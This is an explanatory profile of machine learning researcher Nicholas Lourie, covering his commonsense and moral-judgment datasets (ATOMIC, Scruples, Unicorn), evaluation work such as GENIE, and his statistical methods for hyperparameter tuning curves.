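# Nicholas Lourie: career and research, from the Allen Institute for AI to New York University

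## Career, collaborators and joint projects

Nicholas Lourie is a machine learning researcher and a doctoral candidate in computer science at New York University (NYU). In machine learning, a program called a model learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer writes. Lourie's early papers, from his time at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) in Seattle, are mostly about whether models can predict people's commonsense and moral judgments. His more recent papers are about how researchers can tell whether one model is better than another. Between AI2 and NYU, he worked at the investment firm Two Sigma.

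### From AI2 to NYU

The fullest public account of Lourie's career is a short biography on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks. According to it, he worked at AI2 and then at Two Sigma, where he applied deep learning to financial markets, before starting his doctorate at NYU under He He and Kyunghyun Cho. He "takes seriously the project of building intelligent machines" and hopes that building them will teach him how to make decisions and learn about the world. In his doctoral research, he is looking for better statistical frameworks for designing and evaluating neural networks.

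The biography has no dates, so the dates here come from his papers. The November 2018 preprint of *ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) lists him at AI2, and the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence published the paper in 2019. dblp's bibliography of his work goes back a little further, to a 2018 paper on extracting figures from scientific articles, but it doesn't record affiliations.

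Lourie was at NYU by 2022, though his first paper with both advisers, on the effects of tuning a model's settings, is a preprint from November 2023. *GENIE* (Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2021), a paper on human evaluation that began as a preprint in January 2021, lists his affiliation as NYU in the version for the 2022 EMNLP conference, and a footnote credits his work on it to AI2. His time at Two Sigma came before he started at NYU. Publications can't narrow the dates much, since papers often appear long after the work, and *GENIE* is the only item dblp lists for him in 2022.

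In October 2026, *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a paper on learning about large models from small ones, listed Lourie at both NYU and FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. It names two Meta researchers, Karen Ullrich and Sanae Lotfi, as joint supervisors. He may be at Meta as an intern or in another kind of post, and his contact address is still at NYU.

His job titles at AI2 and Two Sigma, the dates he joined and left, and his education before NYU are unknown. The website of opda, his software library for analysing tuning, has documentation and a contact link but no CV.

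### Mosaic and the study of common sense

AI2's commonsense research was based in a group called Mosaic, led by Yejin Choi, who was also a professor at the University of Washington. Choi (2022) defines commonsense intelligence as the ability to reason intuitively about everyday situations, using background knowledge of how the physical and social world works. This is trivial for people, but machines did so badly at it that, by her account, "commonsense" was until a few years earlier a taboo word for researchers who wanted the mainstream to take them seriously. She calls common sense "the dark matter of intelligence and language" in a newsletter from AI2 (2023), which names her as a senior director.

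The projects listed on AI2's Mosaic site include a system that asks clarifying questions about a moral situation, a study of the limits of social intelligence in language models, and a method for moving commonsense knowledge from a large model into a compact one.

Lourie also worked repeatedly with two other AI2 researchers in this period, Ronan Le Bras and Chandra Bhagavatula. According to his website, Le Bras received his doctorate from Cornell in 2016 and works on large-scale optimization and common sense. He co-wrote ATOMIC and the two projects Lourie led as first author, Scruples (on moral judgments) and Unicorn (on commonsense judgments). Bhagavatula co-wrote ATOMIC and Unicorn.

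Four terms come up in nearly all of this work. The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong a model's predictions are, and training is the process of reducing it. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on examples of a particular task. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. A *hyperparameter* is a setting that someone chooses before training, such as the learning rate (roughly, how far the model moves at each correction), rather than a value the model learns from data. The survey *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2024) states that hyperparameters determine how effective a machine learning system is, and that searching for good values by hand becomes infeasible when there are many of them.

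### ATOMIC and the early benchmarks

ATOMIC is a large collection of if-then statements about everyday life. Sap and colleagues began with about 24,000 short event phrases from stories, books, Google's word-sequence counts and Wiktionary idioms. They replaced the people in these phrases with placeholders, as in "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment", and paid crowd workers to write what a reader could infer from each one.

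The inferences come in nine kinds. Three concern mental states (why X did it, how X feels afterwards, and how others feel). Five concern other events, such as what X had to do beforehand or what Y will probably want to do next. The last concerns how X comes across (someone who calls the police might seem "lawful"). For each kind, up to three workers gave as many as four answers in their own words. This produced 877,108 statements. Other workers checked the answers for a random subset of events and judged 86.2% valid on average.

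The team then trained neural networks on the collection to test whether they could handle new events. To keep near-copies of the training material out of the test, they put all events that began with the same two content words on the same side of the split. Human judges accepted or rejected ten inferences from each network per event and relation. With a separate network for each of the nine relations, the judges accepted 45%. The best alternative used one shared component to read events for the voluntary relations (such as what X wants) and another for the involuntary ones (such as how X feels), and it reached about 48%. The judges accepted 86% of the workers' own answers.

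So the networks had learned something that carried over to unseen events, but more than half of what they produced failed. According to the paper's abstract, sharing components also improved accuracy on both human and automatic evaluation. The human evaluation modestly supports this, but the automatic evaluation is weaker evidence. On BLEU, which measures word overlap with reference answers, the nine separate networks did best on five of the nine relations in the test set. BLEU gives low scores to good answers in unexpected words, so the human judgments probably deserve more trust, but the two measures agree less than the abstract suggests.

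Lourie also co-wrote *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions written by crowd workers. The workers received groups of concepts that have the same relation to a single source concept, and wrote questions that only one concept in the group would answer. Word association alone doesn't help much with such questions. The best model tested, based on Google's BERT, answered 56% of them correctly, compared with 89% for people.

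### Instructions, data and human judges

Underline's biography lists "prompting" among Lourie's subjects at AI2 but doesn't name a paper. Prompting means getting a model to do a task by describing it in words. Judging by its subject matter, *Learning from Task Descriptions* (Weller, Lourie and colleagues, 2020) is the likeliest match, and nothing else in his AI2 bibliography comes as close. The paper's dataset, ZEST, presents each task as a general question and tests a model on tasks it has not trained on. T5, then among the strongest language models, scored 12%.

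Other joint papers deal with research practice. Lourie is the fourth named author of *Writing Code for NLP Research* (Gardner, Neumann and colleagues, 2018), a tutorial that draws on AllenNLP, the AI2 toolkit used to run the ATOMIC experiments. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to inspect training data by tracking a model as it learns. The method records the model's confidence in the right answer to each example, and how much that confidence changes between passes through the data. Examples on which confidence varied widely contributed most to performance on unfamiliar kinds of data. Examples that the model never learned were often ones that a human had labelled wrongly.

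Khashabi and colleagues built GENIE, a public leaderboard, to standardize how people evaluate machine-written text. Automatic scores such as BLEU are cheap but unreliable, while human evaluations differed so much between laboratories that researchers could not compare the results. A research group uploads its model's outputs, GENIE sends them to crowd workers with fixed instructions, and the group receives a score with a margin of error.

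The team based some of the design on experiments. A laboratory that can afford 360 ratings can collect three for each of 120 outputs or one for each of 360. The team collected ratings of T5's answers to elementary science questions on three different days, then simulated both policies by resampling. Collecting one rating per output gave noticeably steadier scores. Basic statistics would predict this, since a second rating of the same answer adds less information than a rating of a new one, but it went against common practice in the field.

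Because no two workers see the same item, nobody can spot a careless worker by comparing answers. GENIE therefore mixes in test questions, half of them reference answers presented as model output and half deliberate mismatches, and uses a statistical model to estimate each worker's accuracy from the results. In simulations, the versions of the model that GENIE's designers favoured caught every bad worker who had answered at least 15 test questions and flagged no good ones. When workers had answered four or fewer, they caught only about one in eight of the bad ones. The screening is worthwhile because a few bad workers can badly distort the results. In a real evaluation of German-to-English translation, the team removed only 5 of 88 workers, but in earlier trials such workers had sometimes completed up to half the tasks.

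The translation results make the best case for GENIE. Human judges gave translations by people 75.2 out of 100 and those by a small baseline model 65.3, but the small model scored higher than the people on BLEU and ROUGE, two common automatic metrics. The leading translation system scored 75.7 with the judges, a tie with the human translators given a margin of two points either way. This fits a little awkwardly with the paper's general remark that machine output was far from what judges consider perfect, since by that standard the human translations were too. By the paper's 2022 version, GENIE had ranked about 50 submissions from ten research groups.

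### Joint work from NYU

Cho and He both teach machine learning courses at NYU. Both co-wrote the tuning papers with Lourie, and Cho also worked with him on several larger collaborations. One of these, Aioli, appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. Its joint first authors are Mayee Chen of Stanford and Michael Hu, another NYU doctoral student whose advisers include Cho (NYU Center for Data Science, *Michael Hu*).

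*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is about how to choose the mix of text used to train a language model. Training text comes in groups such as code, books and scientific papers, and their proportions affect what the model is good at. Trying every mixture would take far too many training runs, so researchers have devised shortcuts. Chen, Hu and colleagues tested several of these and found that none consistently beat giving every group an equal share.

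To find out why, they rewrote four of the methods in a common mathematical form. Each one, they showed, implicitly assumes a "mixing law", a formula that predicts the loss on each group from the proportions. For methods that adjust the mixture during training, the law comes down to this:

next loss on group *i* = current loss on group *i* − Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ*p*ⱼ

Here *p*ⱼ is the share of the next round's text that comes from group *j*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is how much training on group *j* helps with group *i*. Some methods also multiply the sum by a scaling factor. Given the *A* values, a method can shift the mixture toward the groups that help most overall.

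Laws of this type fit real training runs well, explaining about 97% of the variation in loss, but the methods used inaccurate values for *A*ᵢⱼ. DoReMi in effect sets every *A*ᵢⱼ between different groups to zero, which assumes, for example, that training on code doesn't help with scientific papers. Skill-It measures these values in advance by training on each group alone, then only rescales them during the real run. The further a method's values were from the best-fitting ones, the worse it tended to perform compared with equal shares.

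Aioli uses the same law but estimates the table from the losses and mixtures so far in the current training run. After each round, it multiplies each group's share by an exponential factor that grows with the group's total estimated benefit, then rescales the shares to add up to one. For example, if two groups each have a 50% share and their total benefits are 0.3 and 0.1, the next mixture with a step size of one is about 55% to 45%.

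The team tested this on models with 160 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far smaller than commercial systems. Aioli beat equal shares on all six combinations of data, but only by an average of 0.27 points of perplexity, a rescaled form of the loss. The older methods each did worse than equal shares on at least one combination, by as much as 6.9 points, and most of them needed extra training runs. Aioli was more useful for adjusting a mixture that the researchers had learned on a short run and carried over to a longer one, where it helped in 28 of 30 cases, by 1.2 points on average. Whether any of this holds for much larger models is an open question.

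AION-1 belongs to a different line of work, AI for the natural sciences. It is a foundation model for astronomy, a large model that researchers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. It is also "omnimodal", meaning it handles many types of data together. ML Anthology's *Lourie, Nicholas* lists it at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 with 25 authors, Lourie eighteenth and the astrophysicist Shirley Ho last. Ho (2026) explains the ambition behind such models in *Building an AI Polymath*, arguing that most scientific AI is too narrowly tailored to one field or type of data and that a "polymathic" model would combine many.

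Lourie had worked with much of this team before. *Contextual Counting*, a 2024 study of how transformers (the standard design for language models) handle a counting task, shares thirteen of its fifteen authors with AION-1. A bibliography at csauthors.net, *Nicholas Lourie*, lists another astronomy paper, from October 2025, on turning spectra into a form that a model can process.

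## Predicting moral and commonsense judgments: Scruples and Unicorn

The two projects Lourie led at AI2 were Scruples, a dataset for predicting how people will judge someone's behaviour, and Unicorn, a model that answers commonsense questions. Both papers appeared at the AAAI conference in 2021. Each also introduced a way of measuring models, and these methods have probably remained useful longer than the scores the papers reported.

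### The Scruples dataset

*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021), which began as a 2020 preprint, belongs to descriptive ethics, the study of what people judge right or wrong, rather than prescriptive ethics, the study of how people should act. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi distinguish between people deciding which norms to build into AI systems and the systems anticipating the norms of the communities they operate in. The paper addresses only the second problem.

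The larger part of the dataset, the Anecdotes, comes from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe something they did or might do, and readers vote in the comments on who was in the wrong. It has 32,766 stories and 626,714 votes, from November 2018 to April 2019. In the development set, 54% of votes blamed the other person, 30% blamed the story's author, 9% blamed nobody, 5% blamed everybody and 2% asked for more information.

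Voters agree on some stories and split on others. In one, the author shut the door on a salesperson, and all seven voters blamed the salesperson. In another, the author kept quiet about a friend who was cheating on his wife, and seven voters blamed the author while eight blamed the other party. A model therefore has to predict how the votes divide, which is nearly even for the second story.

The team used a forum because fiction and non-fiction tend to misrepresent the situations people actually face, and examples written by crowd workers often contain accidental patterns that a model can exploit. A forum has its own problems, such as people editing their stories after reading the comments. The team used the original text, which a bot preserves, and counted only direct replies to the story.

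The smaller part, the Dilemmas, has 10,000 pairs of short action descriptions taken from the story titles. For each pair, five crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged which action was less ethical. In one pair, all five thought telling a mother and grandmother to try to keep their toddler quiet in the library was worse than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

The team paired the actions at random, so many of the comparisons are odd, and often neither action is clearly worse. This may have spoiled one experiment. Moral foundations theory holds that people weigh a small number of basic concerns, such as care and fairness, in moral decisions. To look for something similar, the team collected judgments from 1,000 more people on the same 20 pairs and tried to explain the answers with a few underlying traits, but the traits explained very little. Since the team used a simple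 linear model and random pairs, this isn't much evidence against the theory.

### The best possible score

A model cannot get a perfect score when people disagree. Suppose 60% of people would blame a story's author and 40% would blame someone else. A model that always gives the majority answer will match a randomly chosen judge 60% of the time, and no model can do better. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Google Research makes a related argument that the field's habit of assuming one right label for every input fails in areas such as ethics.

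Comparing models with people doesn't solve this, because one person is a poor predictor of how a crowd will divide. Lourie and his co-authors instead compare models with an imaginary "oracle". For each story, the oracle has the exact probability that a random member of the community would cast each vote, which is what you would get by averaging infinitely many judges. It doesn't have the votes actually cast.

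Nobody has these probabilities, but it is possible to estimate how well the oracle would score. The estimate is called BEST performance, short for "Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus", and it takes three steps:

1. Fit a Dirichlet distribution to all the vote counts in the dataset. A Dirichlet is a probability distribution over ways of dividing a whole into shares, so the fitted one describes how opinion typically splits. It has one parameter, α, for each possible answer.
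2. Add each item's vote counts to the parameters. If they were (1, 1) and five people voted 4 to 1, the result would be (5, 2). This puts the expected majority at 71%, a little more cautious than the raw 80%.
3. Draw a plausible true split from the new distribution, score it against the actual votes as if it were the oracle's prediction, repeat this 2,000 to 10,000 times and average.

The Allen Institute for AI's online calculator, *What's the BEST performance on your data?*, includes a small example in which five people vote 3 to 2 on one question and 0 to 5 on another. It estimates the best accuracy at only 76%, largely because the 3 to 2 vote could easily have gone the other way if five other people had voted.

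In simulations where the team could calculate the oracle's true score, BEST was off by 0.1% on data resembling the Anecdotes. With only three votes per item, the error was about 1% for accuracy and 3% for F1, a measure that balances missed labels against false ones.

The method assumes that votes are independent of each other and that the number of votes is unrelated to how people vote. This is reasonable for the Dilemmas, where each pair had a fixed number of paid judges. It is less reasonable for the forum, where readers can see earlier comments before they vote (though the comments appear below the reply box) and some stories drew thousands more votes than others. If voters copy each other, the final split depends partly on who happened to comment first. No model could predict that from the story, so BEST would set the target too high.

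### Separating disagreement from uncertainty

Most classifiers end with a softmax, a function that turns the model's raw outputs into probabilities that add up to one. A softmax output of 0.5 for "the author is wrong" could mean that half of people blame the author, or that either everyone or no one does and the model can't predict which.

The fix in Scruples is to have the model output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. If *z*ⱼ is the raw output for answer *j*, then

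αⱼ = exp(*z*ⱼ), and the expected share of votes for answer *j* is αⱼ / Σₖ αₖ

The expected share is exactly what a softmax would give, but the sum of the α values adds information, because a higher sum means a more certain prediction of the split. With two possible answers, the parameters (1, 1) and (50, 50) both have a mean of 0.5. But (1, 1) makes every split from 0–100 to 100–0 equally likely, so it gives no indication of how much people disagree. With (50, 50), about 95% of the probability is on splits between 40–60 and 60–40, which is a confident prediction that people disagree.

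Training also needs a different loss, because the usual one compares the model's output with only the majority answer and so treats a 7 to 8 vote the same as a 0 to 15 vote. The new Dirichlet-multinomial loss distinguishes them because it is based on how probable the full vote count was under the model's predicted distribution.

In a sample output on the Allen Institute for AI's *Norms* page, a demo of the models, the model compared "Volunteering at my school" with "Fighting with my sibling". Its parameters were about 0.6 and 12.4, so it predicted that 96% of people would find fighting less ethical. For a two-sentence story about never texting friends back, the model gave a 40% share to blaming the story's author and 31% to blaming the other party. The five parameters behind that prediction added up to only 2.9, which represents about as much confidence as three votes would give.

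It is less clear that the Dirichlet output improves predictions. Lourie and his co-authors also trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, with an ordinary softmax on the average of all the votes. On the development data, this version tied with the Dirichlet version on both parts of Scruples. The benefit seems to come mostly from using every vote instead of just the majority. The scores in the paper depend only on the expected shares, so they don't measure whether the model's certainty is accurate.

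### Results in 2020 and later work

The main score is cross-entropy, a loss that compares the predicted split with the actual votes. When people disagree, even a perfect prediction has a loss above zero. For the 7 to 8 split on the story about the cheating friend, that loss would be 0.69.

| Test cross-entropy (lower is better) | Anecdotes | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for every answer | 1.609 | 0.693 |
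| BERT with Dirichlet output | 1.063 | 0.593 |
| RoBERTa with Dirichlet output | 1.030 | 0.566 |
| BEST | 0.742 | 0.498 |

On both parts, RoBERTa's score was about two thirds of the way from the score for assigning every answer equal probability to BEST. This overstates its performance on the Anecdotes, where the five answers are far from equally common. Based on the label frequencies, a model that ignored the stories and always predicted the forum's overall split should score roughly 1.13. (The paper lists 1.609 for a baseline of this kind, which seems inconsistent with those frequencies.) Measured from 1.13, RoBERTa's score was only about a quarter of the way to BEST.

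On the Dilemmas, RoBERTa's F1 score of 0.783 was close to the human score of 0.804. On the Anecdotes, it scored 0.302, compared with 0.490 for people and 0.707 for BEST. These results fit the team's interpretation that the models could learn simple moral judgments but had trouble following complicated stories.

These scores are now out of date, but rerunning the test on a current model wouldn't be a fair update, because language models train heavily on Reddit, including this forum, and may have memorized the posts. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) used a language model to rewrite forum posts as ordinary dilemmas, asked it three times whether each one came from the forum, and kept only the 1,618 dilemmas (7.2%) that it never identified as coming from there. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) instead used 2,939 posts from the first three months of 2025, to reduce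 overlap with known training data.

Other researchers have since studied different questions. The experiments in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) put irrelevant text before a request for one of the forum's five verdicts. *SOLAR* (2025) predicts the judgments of individuals, using the forum's eight most active members in the dataset. Scruples combines people's votes, which hides differences between individuals. A 7 to 8 vote depends on the fifteen voters as well as the story, and they may divide along the same lines on the next story. These studies use different posts and tasks, so their scores aren't comparable with those from 2020.

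### Whose norms?

An obvious objection to Scruples is that commenters on one Reddit forum don't represent anyone else, and that winning a vote there doesn't make an action right. Lourie and his co-authors largely accept this. In their ethics statement, they warn that "one community's norms may be inappropriate when applied to another", urge developers to consider the norms of their own users' communities, and advise against deploying the models or data without careful evaluation.

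That is a good answer as long as the models only describe opinion. But the *Norms* demo presents the work as a step towards AI agents that apply the norms of their communities, and an agent that acts on a predicted vote is using that vote as a standard. Someone then has to choose the community and decide what to do when its majority is wrong. The paper leaves those decisions to people and doesn't suggest how to make them.

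The paper says little about AI safety in the broader sense. A short passage on the need to align AI with human interests cites I. J. Good, a computing pioneer who wrote in the 1960s about the benefits and dangers of an "intelligence explosion", along with later warnings about superintelligence. It calls machine ethics critical to the long-term success of beneficial AI. The demo page makes the more practical argument that AI systems already miss basic norms that nobody disputes, and that developers can stop them from bullying people without first solving the trolley problem. Lourie doesn't seem to have said more about AI safety in public since then. Underline's biography lists machine ethics among his past subjects at AI2.

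AI2's best-known work on machine ethics is Delphi, a system that answers moral questions in a few words ("it's rude"). Lourie is not among its authors, although Le Bras, Bhagavatula and Choi are. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, list four datasets as the source of its 1.7 million training judgments, and Scruples isn't one of them. The 2021 version could also compare two actions, and seems to have used Scruples for that. Delphi's link to Unicorn is clearer, because the team used Unicorn as its starting point. Delphi matched crowd workers' labels on 92.8% of new examples, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, which was not trained on those labels. Most of the workers were educated white Americans, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge pervasive biases. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to the first version, makes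 the deeper criticism that a system that gives moral judgments creates and reinforces norms, whatever its makers call it. This criticism applies less to Scruples, which is mainly a dataset, although its public demo also gave judgments.

### Unicorn and Rainbow

The Delphi team started from a commonsense model because moral judgments often depend on ordinary knowledge of how the world works. In *UNICORN on RAINBOW*, Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) built that model, Unicorn, while studying how much it helps to train a model on other commonsense tasks before training it on a new one.

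The team combined six existing multiple-choice benchmarks under the name Rainbow. One question in PIQA, one of the six, is how to find something lost on a carpet. The correct answer is to cover the end of the vacuum cleaner with a hair net, not a solid seal. The team then compared three ways of using five of the tasks to help with the sixth. *Multitask training* mixes all six tasks. *Sequential training* starts with the other five, then continues on the target task alone. *Multitask fine-tuning* starts with all six, then continues on the target task.

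The table gives accuracy on development data for T5-Large, a version of the T5 language model with 770 million parameters.

| Task | What it tests | Target task only | Multitask | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| αNLI | Best explanation linking two parts of a story | 77.8% | 78.4% | 79.5% |
| CosmosQA | Reading between the lines of everyday stories | 81.9% | 81.1% | 83.2% |
| HellaSwag | Most plausible ending | 82.8% | 81.3% | 83.0% |
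| PIQA | Physical common sense | 80.2% | 80.7% | 82.2% |
| SocialIQA | Motives and reactions | 73.8% | 74.8% | 75.5% |
| WinoGrande | Which of two things fits a blank in a sentence | 77.0% | 72.1% | 78.7% |

Sequential training beat training on the target alone on all six tasks. Training on all the datasets at once lowered scores on three of them, including by almost five points on WinoGrande. Multitask fine-tuning came within 0.6 points of sequential training on every task, so finishing on the target task by itself seems to be the important step.

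Most of these gains are small, and accuracy on a full dataset hides what may matter more to someone starting a new project, which is how much data they need to collect. A new dataset can easily cost tens of thousands of dollars. The paper's *cost equivalent curves* measure the saving directly. To draw one, the team trains the ordinary method and the new method on different amounts of target data and fits a curve of accuracy against data for each. For every amount of data *n*, they then look up the accuracy the ordinary method reaches and find how much data the new method needs to match it:

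*g*(*n*) = *f*ₙₑᵥ⁻¹(*f*ₒₗₔ(*n*))

Here *f*ₒₗₔ and *f*ₙₑᵥ are the accuracy curves of the ordinary and new methods. The calculation works only if accuracy keeps rising with more data, which is usually close to true.

A model trained simultaneously on Rainbow and about 5,000 questions from CommonsenseQA, a benchmark Lourie had co-written earlier, is as accurate as one trained on about 10,000 CommonsenseQA questions alone. If Rainbow is replaced with GLUE, a popular collection of general language tasks, the model needs more than 10,000 questions to reach the same accuracy. The curve counts only CommonsenseQA questions, which makes sense for someone who can download Rainbow for free, but it leaves out the extra computing.

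The curves also suggest why earlier studies of multitask training disagreed. Mixing tasks tended to help when target data was scarce and could hurt when it was plentiful, so teams with different amounts of data could reach opposite conclusions. Data savings were greater with larger models. But the team trained every size for the same number of steps, and small models need more steps to learn, so the comparison may be unfair to them.

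Rainbow helped with commonsense tasks more than GLUE and its harder successor SuperGLUE did, but some of that advantage may be because T5 had already trained on both of those before the experiments began. Training on ATOMIC, the collection of if-then statements Lourie had helped build, did little for any task except SocialIQA, whose makers had used ATOMIC to write it. The team tested ATOMIC only with multitask training, and notes that sequential training might have produced a different result.

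Unicorn is the largest T5 model, with 11 billion parameters, trained further on Rainbow. After fine-tuning on each target task, it set records on eight benchmarks, including 93.9% on HellaSwag, where the previous best was 85.5% and people score 95.6%. Much of that jump probably comes from the model's size. The paper's leaderboards include a plain T5 of the same size for only two benchmarks, and Unicorn beats it by 1.5 points on CosmosQA and 1.2 on CommonsenseQA.

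The authors suggest drawing the same curves for resources other than data, such as computing time. One of their examples is hyperparameter tuning, where a curve could show how many fewer settings a more sophisticated search has to try than random search to reach the same result.

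## Measuring how much tuning explains a model's score

The Unicorn paper mentioned hyperparameter tuning only in passing, but tuning became Lourie's main subject at NYU. Suppose a researcher tries 100 settings on their new model and five on an older one, then reports that the new model scores higher. The two final scores don't show whether the new model is better or was just tuned more.

Such mistakes can mislead a whole field. In *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023), Lourie, Cho and He point out that many earlier language models now lose to models a tenth of their size, mainly because the smaller ones have better hyperparameters. They also say that poor handling of hyperparameters led to the belief that developers should increase model size faster than the amount of training data, which a 2022 study overturned.

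### Tuning curves

A *tuning curve* plots the best score found against the number of hyperparameter settings tried. If one model's curve is higher after five tries and another's is higher after 50, the better choice depends on how much tuning you can do. If a curve has gone flat, more tuning probably won't help much. Jesse Dodge and colleagues proposed the first way to estimate these curves in the 2019 paper *Show Your Work*.

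The curve also depends on how the researcher searches, so a fair comparison needs one search method for both models. Lourie uses *random search*, which draws each setting independently at random from ranges chosen in advance and keeps the best result. It is a simple method, and the independence makes the mathematics easy. Let *F*(*y*) be the probability that a single try scores *y* or less. The best of *k* tries scores *y* or less only if all *k* of them do, so the probability of that is

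*F*ₖ(*y*) = *F*(*y*)ᵏ

The distribution of single tries therefore determines the entire tuning curve. The median best score after *k* tries is the score *y* at which *F*(*y*)ᵏ = 0.5, or *F*(*y*) = 0.5^(1/*k*). For ten tries, *F*(*y*) is 0.933, so the best of ten beats the 93rd percentile of single tries half the time. For 48 tries, the median best score is almost at the 99th percentile.

Earlier work mostly plotted the mean best score. Lourie and colleagues prefer the median because it is easier to interpret (half of all searches do better and half do worse) and easier to estimate. A very small chance of an enormous score can greatly change the mean but barely affects the median.

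### Putting a confidence band around the curve

An estimated curve can look fine but be badly wrong when it is based on only a few dozen tries. Lourie and colleagues took existing search results for two kinds of neural network that sort news articles by topic, an MLP and an LSTM, and drew two samples of 25 tries for each. In the first sample, the LSTM overtook the MLP after 13 tries according to one standard estimator and after 20 according to another. In the second sample, the LSTM never overtook the MLP.

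The usual way to measure this kind of uncertainty is the bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores many times to measure how much the estimate varies. It works badly for tuning curves because they depend on the best scores, and no resample can contain a score higher than the highest one observed. In simulations with 50 tries, bootstrap bands with a nominal 95% coverage came close to that level at the start of the curve but fell sharply below it further along. Raphael Tang and colleagues found this problem for one estimator in 2020, and Lourie, Cho and He later found it for a second.

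Their alternative is a *confidence band*, a region that contains the whole true curve with a stated probability. They build it in two stages, starting with limits on *F*. They first sort the *n* scores from lowest to highest. The true percentile of the *i*-th score is unknown, but if scores vary continuously, it follows a Beta(*i*, *n* + 1 − *i*) distribution whatever the model. This gives an interval for the percentile of each observed score. All the intervals must hold at once, so each must be wider than it would be for a single score, and a simulation determines by how much. Since *F* never decreases, limits at the observed scores also limit it between them.

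The second stage raises the lower and upper limits on *F* to the power *k* and takes the median of each result. The upper limit on *F* gives the lower limit on the tuning curve, because a higher *F* means that fewer tries score well. The band for the curve contains the whole true curve exactly when the band for *F* contains the true *F*, so a 95% confidence band for *F* gives a 95% confidence band for the curve across all values of *k* at once. A band that only covered each point 95% of the time would miss some part of the curve much more than 5% of the time.

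Any valid band for *F* works, but some are far more useful than others. The best-known bands, from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, have the same width everywhere. With 48 tries and 80% confidence, they extend about 15 percentage points either way, so they allow for the best of the 48 scores being as low as the 85th percentile. The median best of five tries is at the 87th percentile, so these bands put no upper limit on the curve beyond the fourth try.

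That is needlessly pessimistic, because with 48 tries the standard deviation of the top score's true percentile is about 2 points, compared with 7 for a score in the middle. In 2008, Learned-Miller and DeStefano devised bands that narrow at the extremes for this reason. With the same 48 tries, these provide an upper limit up to about the eighth try. The bands were slow to compute, so Lourie and his co-authors reworked the calculation so that it needs one round of simulation instead of many.

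### How well the bands work

To test the bands, the team ran DeBERTa and its successor DeBERTaV3, two language models from Microsoft, with 1,024 random settings each on MultiNLI, a benchmark about whether one sentence follows from another. They fitted a smooth distribution to each model's scores and treated it as the true distribution. Then they simulated 1,024 searches of 48 tries and counted how often the band contained the whole true curve. That frequency matched the stated confidence at every level.

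A proof shows that the bands are exact for any continuous distribution, so this is mostly a check on the software. The check was worthwhile because opda's *Changelog* (2024), the release history of Lourie's software library, lists a December 2023 fix for a bug that had made coverage too high, especially in small samples.

With 48 tries per model, the 80% bands for DeBERTa and DeBERTaV3 didn't overlap over a substantial part of the curve, which Lourie and his co-authors call strong evidence. They suggest calling evidence fair if each band excludes the other model's estimated curve, and weak if only one band does, though this is a tentative rule of thumb, not a formal test. They also conclude that DeBERTaV3 beats DeBERTa at every tuning budget. That goes further than 48 tries can support, since the bands have no upper limit after about the eighth try, but the result was much the same when they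 used all 1,024 tries.

They also give a rule for planning experiments. Bounding the first *k* tries at 80% confidence takes about 6.25 × *k* tries. The rule comes from DeBERTaV3, but it should hold for other models too, because the point where the upper limit runs out depends only on the number of tries and the confidence level. Before that point, the band is narrower for models that are easier to tune. Bounding the first ten tries takes about 63 training runs. A DeBERTaV3 run took a little over four hours on average, so 63 runs would take about eleven days on one graphics processor. That many runs is feasible for a small model but out of the question for a very large one.

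The guarantee also requires independent tries, so it doesn't cover search methods that use earlier results to choose the next setting. Hyperband, a popular method that saves time by stopping unpromising runs early, can qualify if the researcher fixes the stopping thresholds beforehand.

A bigger limitation is that the curve depends on the search ranges. Any model looks easy to tune if the ranges are narrow enough and contain good settings. Lourie and his co-authors acknowledge this, and they chose their own ranges from intuition and experience. A researcher could still favour a new method by giving it better ranges than its rival, though readers can at least inspect the ranges if the paper lists them.

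### The shape of the loss near the best settings

Because these bands rely on almost no assumptions about *F*, they can't extend much beyond the data. Extrapolating requires some idea of the shape of *F*, which Lourie, He and Cho (2025) derive in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*.

The loss is like the height of a landscape in which every location is a choice of hyperparameters. Parts of the landscape can be very rough. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein found in 2024 that the border between settings that train successfully and settings that fail can be fractal. But near its lowest point, a smooth landscape looks like a bowl, and its height is approximately a quadratic function of position. As random search finds better settings, the region containing even better ones shrinks towards the bottom of the bowl, where the approximation is best.

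Let α be the loss at the bottom. In a quadratic bowl, the distance from the bottom to the points with loss *y* is proportional to the square root of *y* − α. If the loss depends on γ independent directions, the settings with a loss of *y* or less fill an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to (*y* − α)^(γ/2). Random search is about equally likely to land anywhere in such a small region, so the probability of a loss of *y* or less is proportional to the volume:

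*F*(*y*) = ((*y* − α) / (β − α))^(γ/2)

The formula shows how quickly the search runs into diminishing returns. Halving the excess loss, *y* − α, divides the probability of success by 2^(γ/2), so it takes about twice as many tries when γ is 2 and four times as many when γ is 4. Cutting the excess to an eighth takes 8 times as many tries when γ is 2 and 64 times as many when γ is 4.

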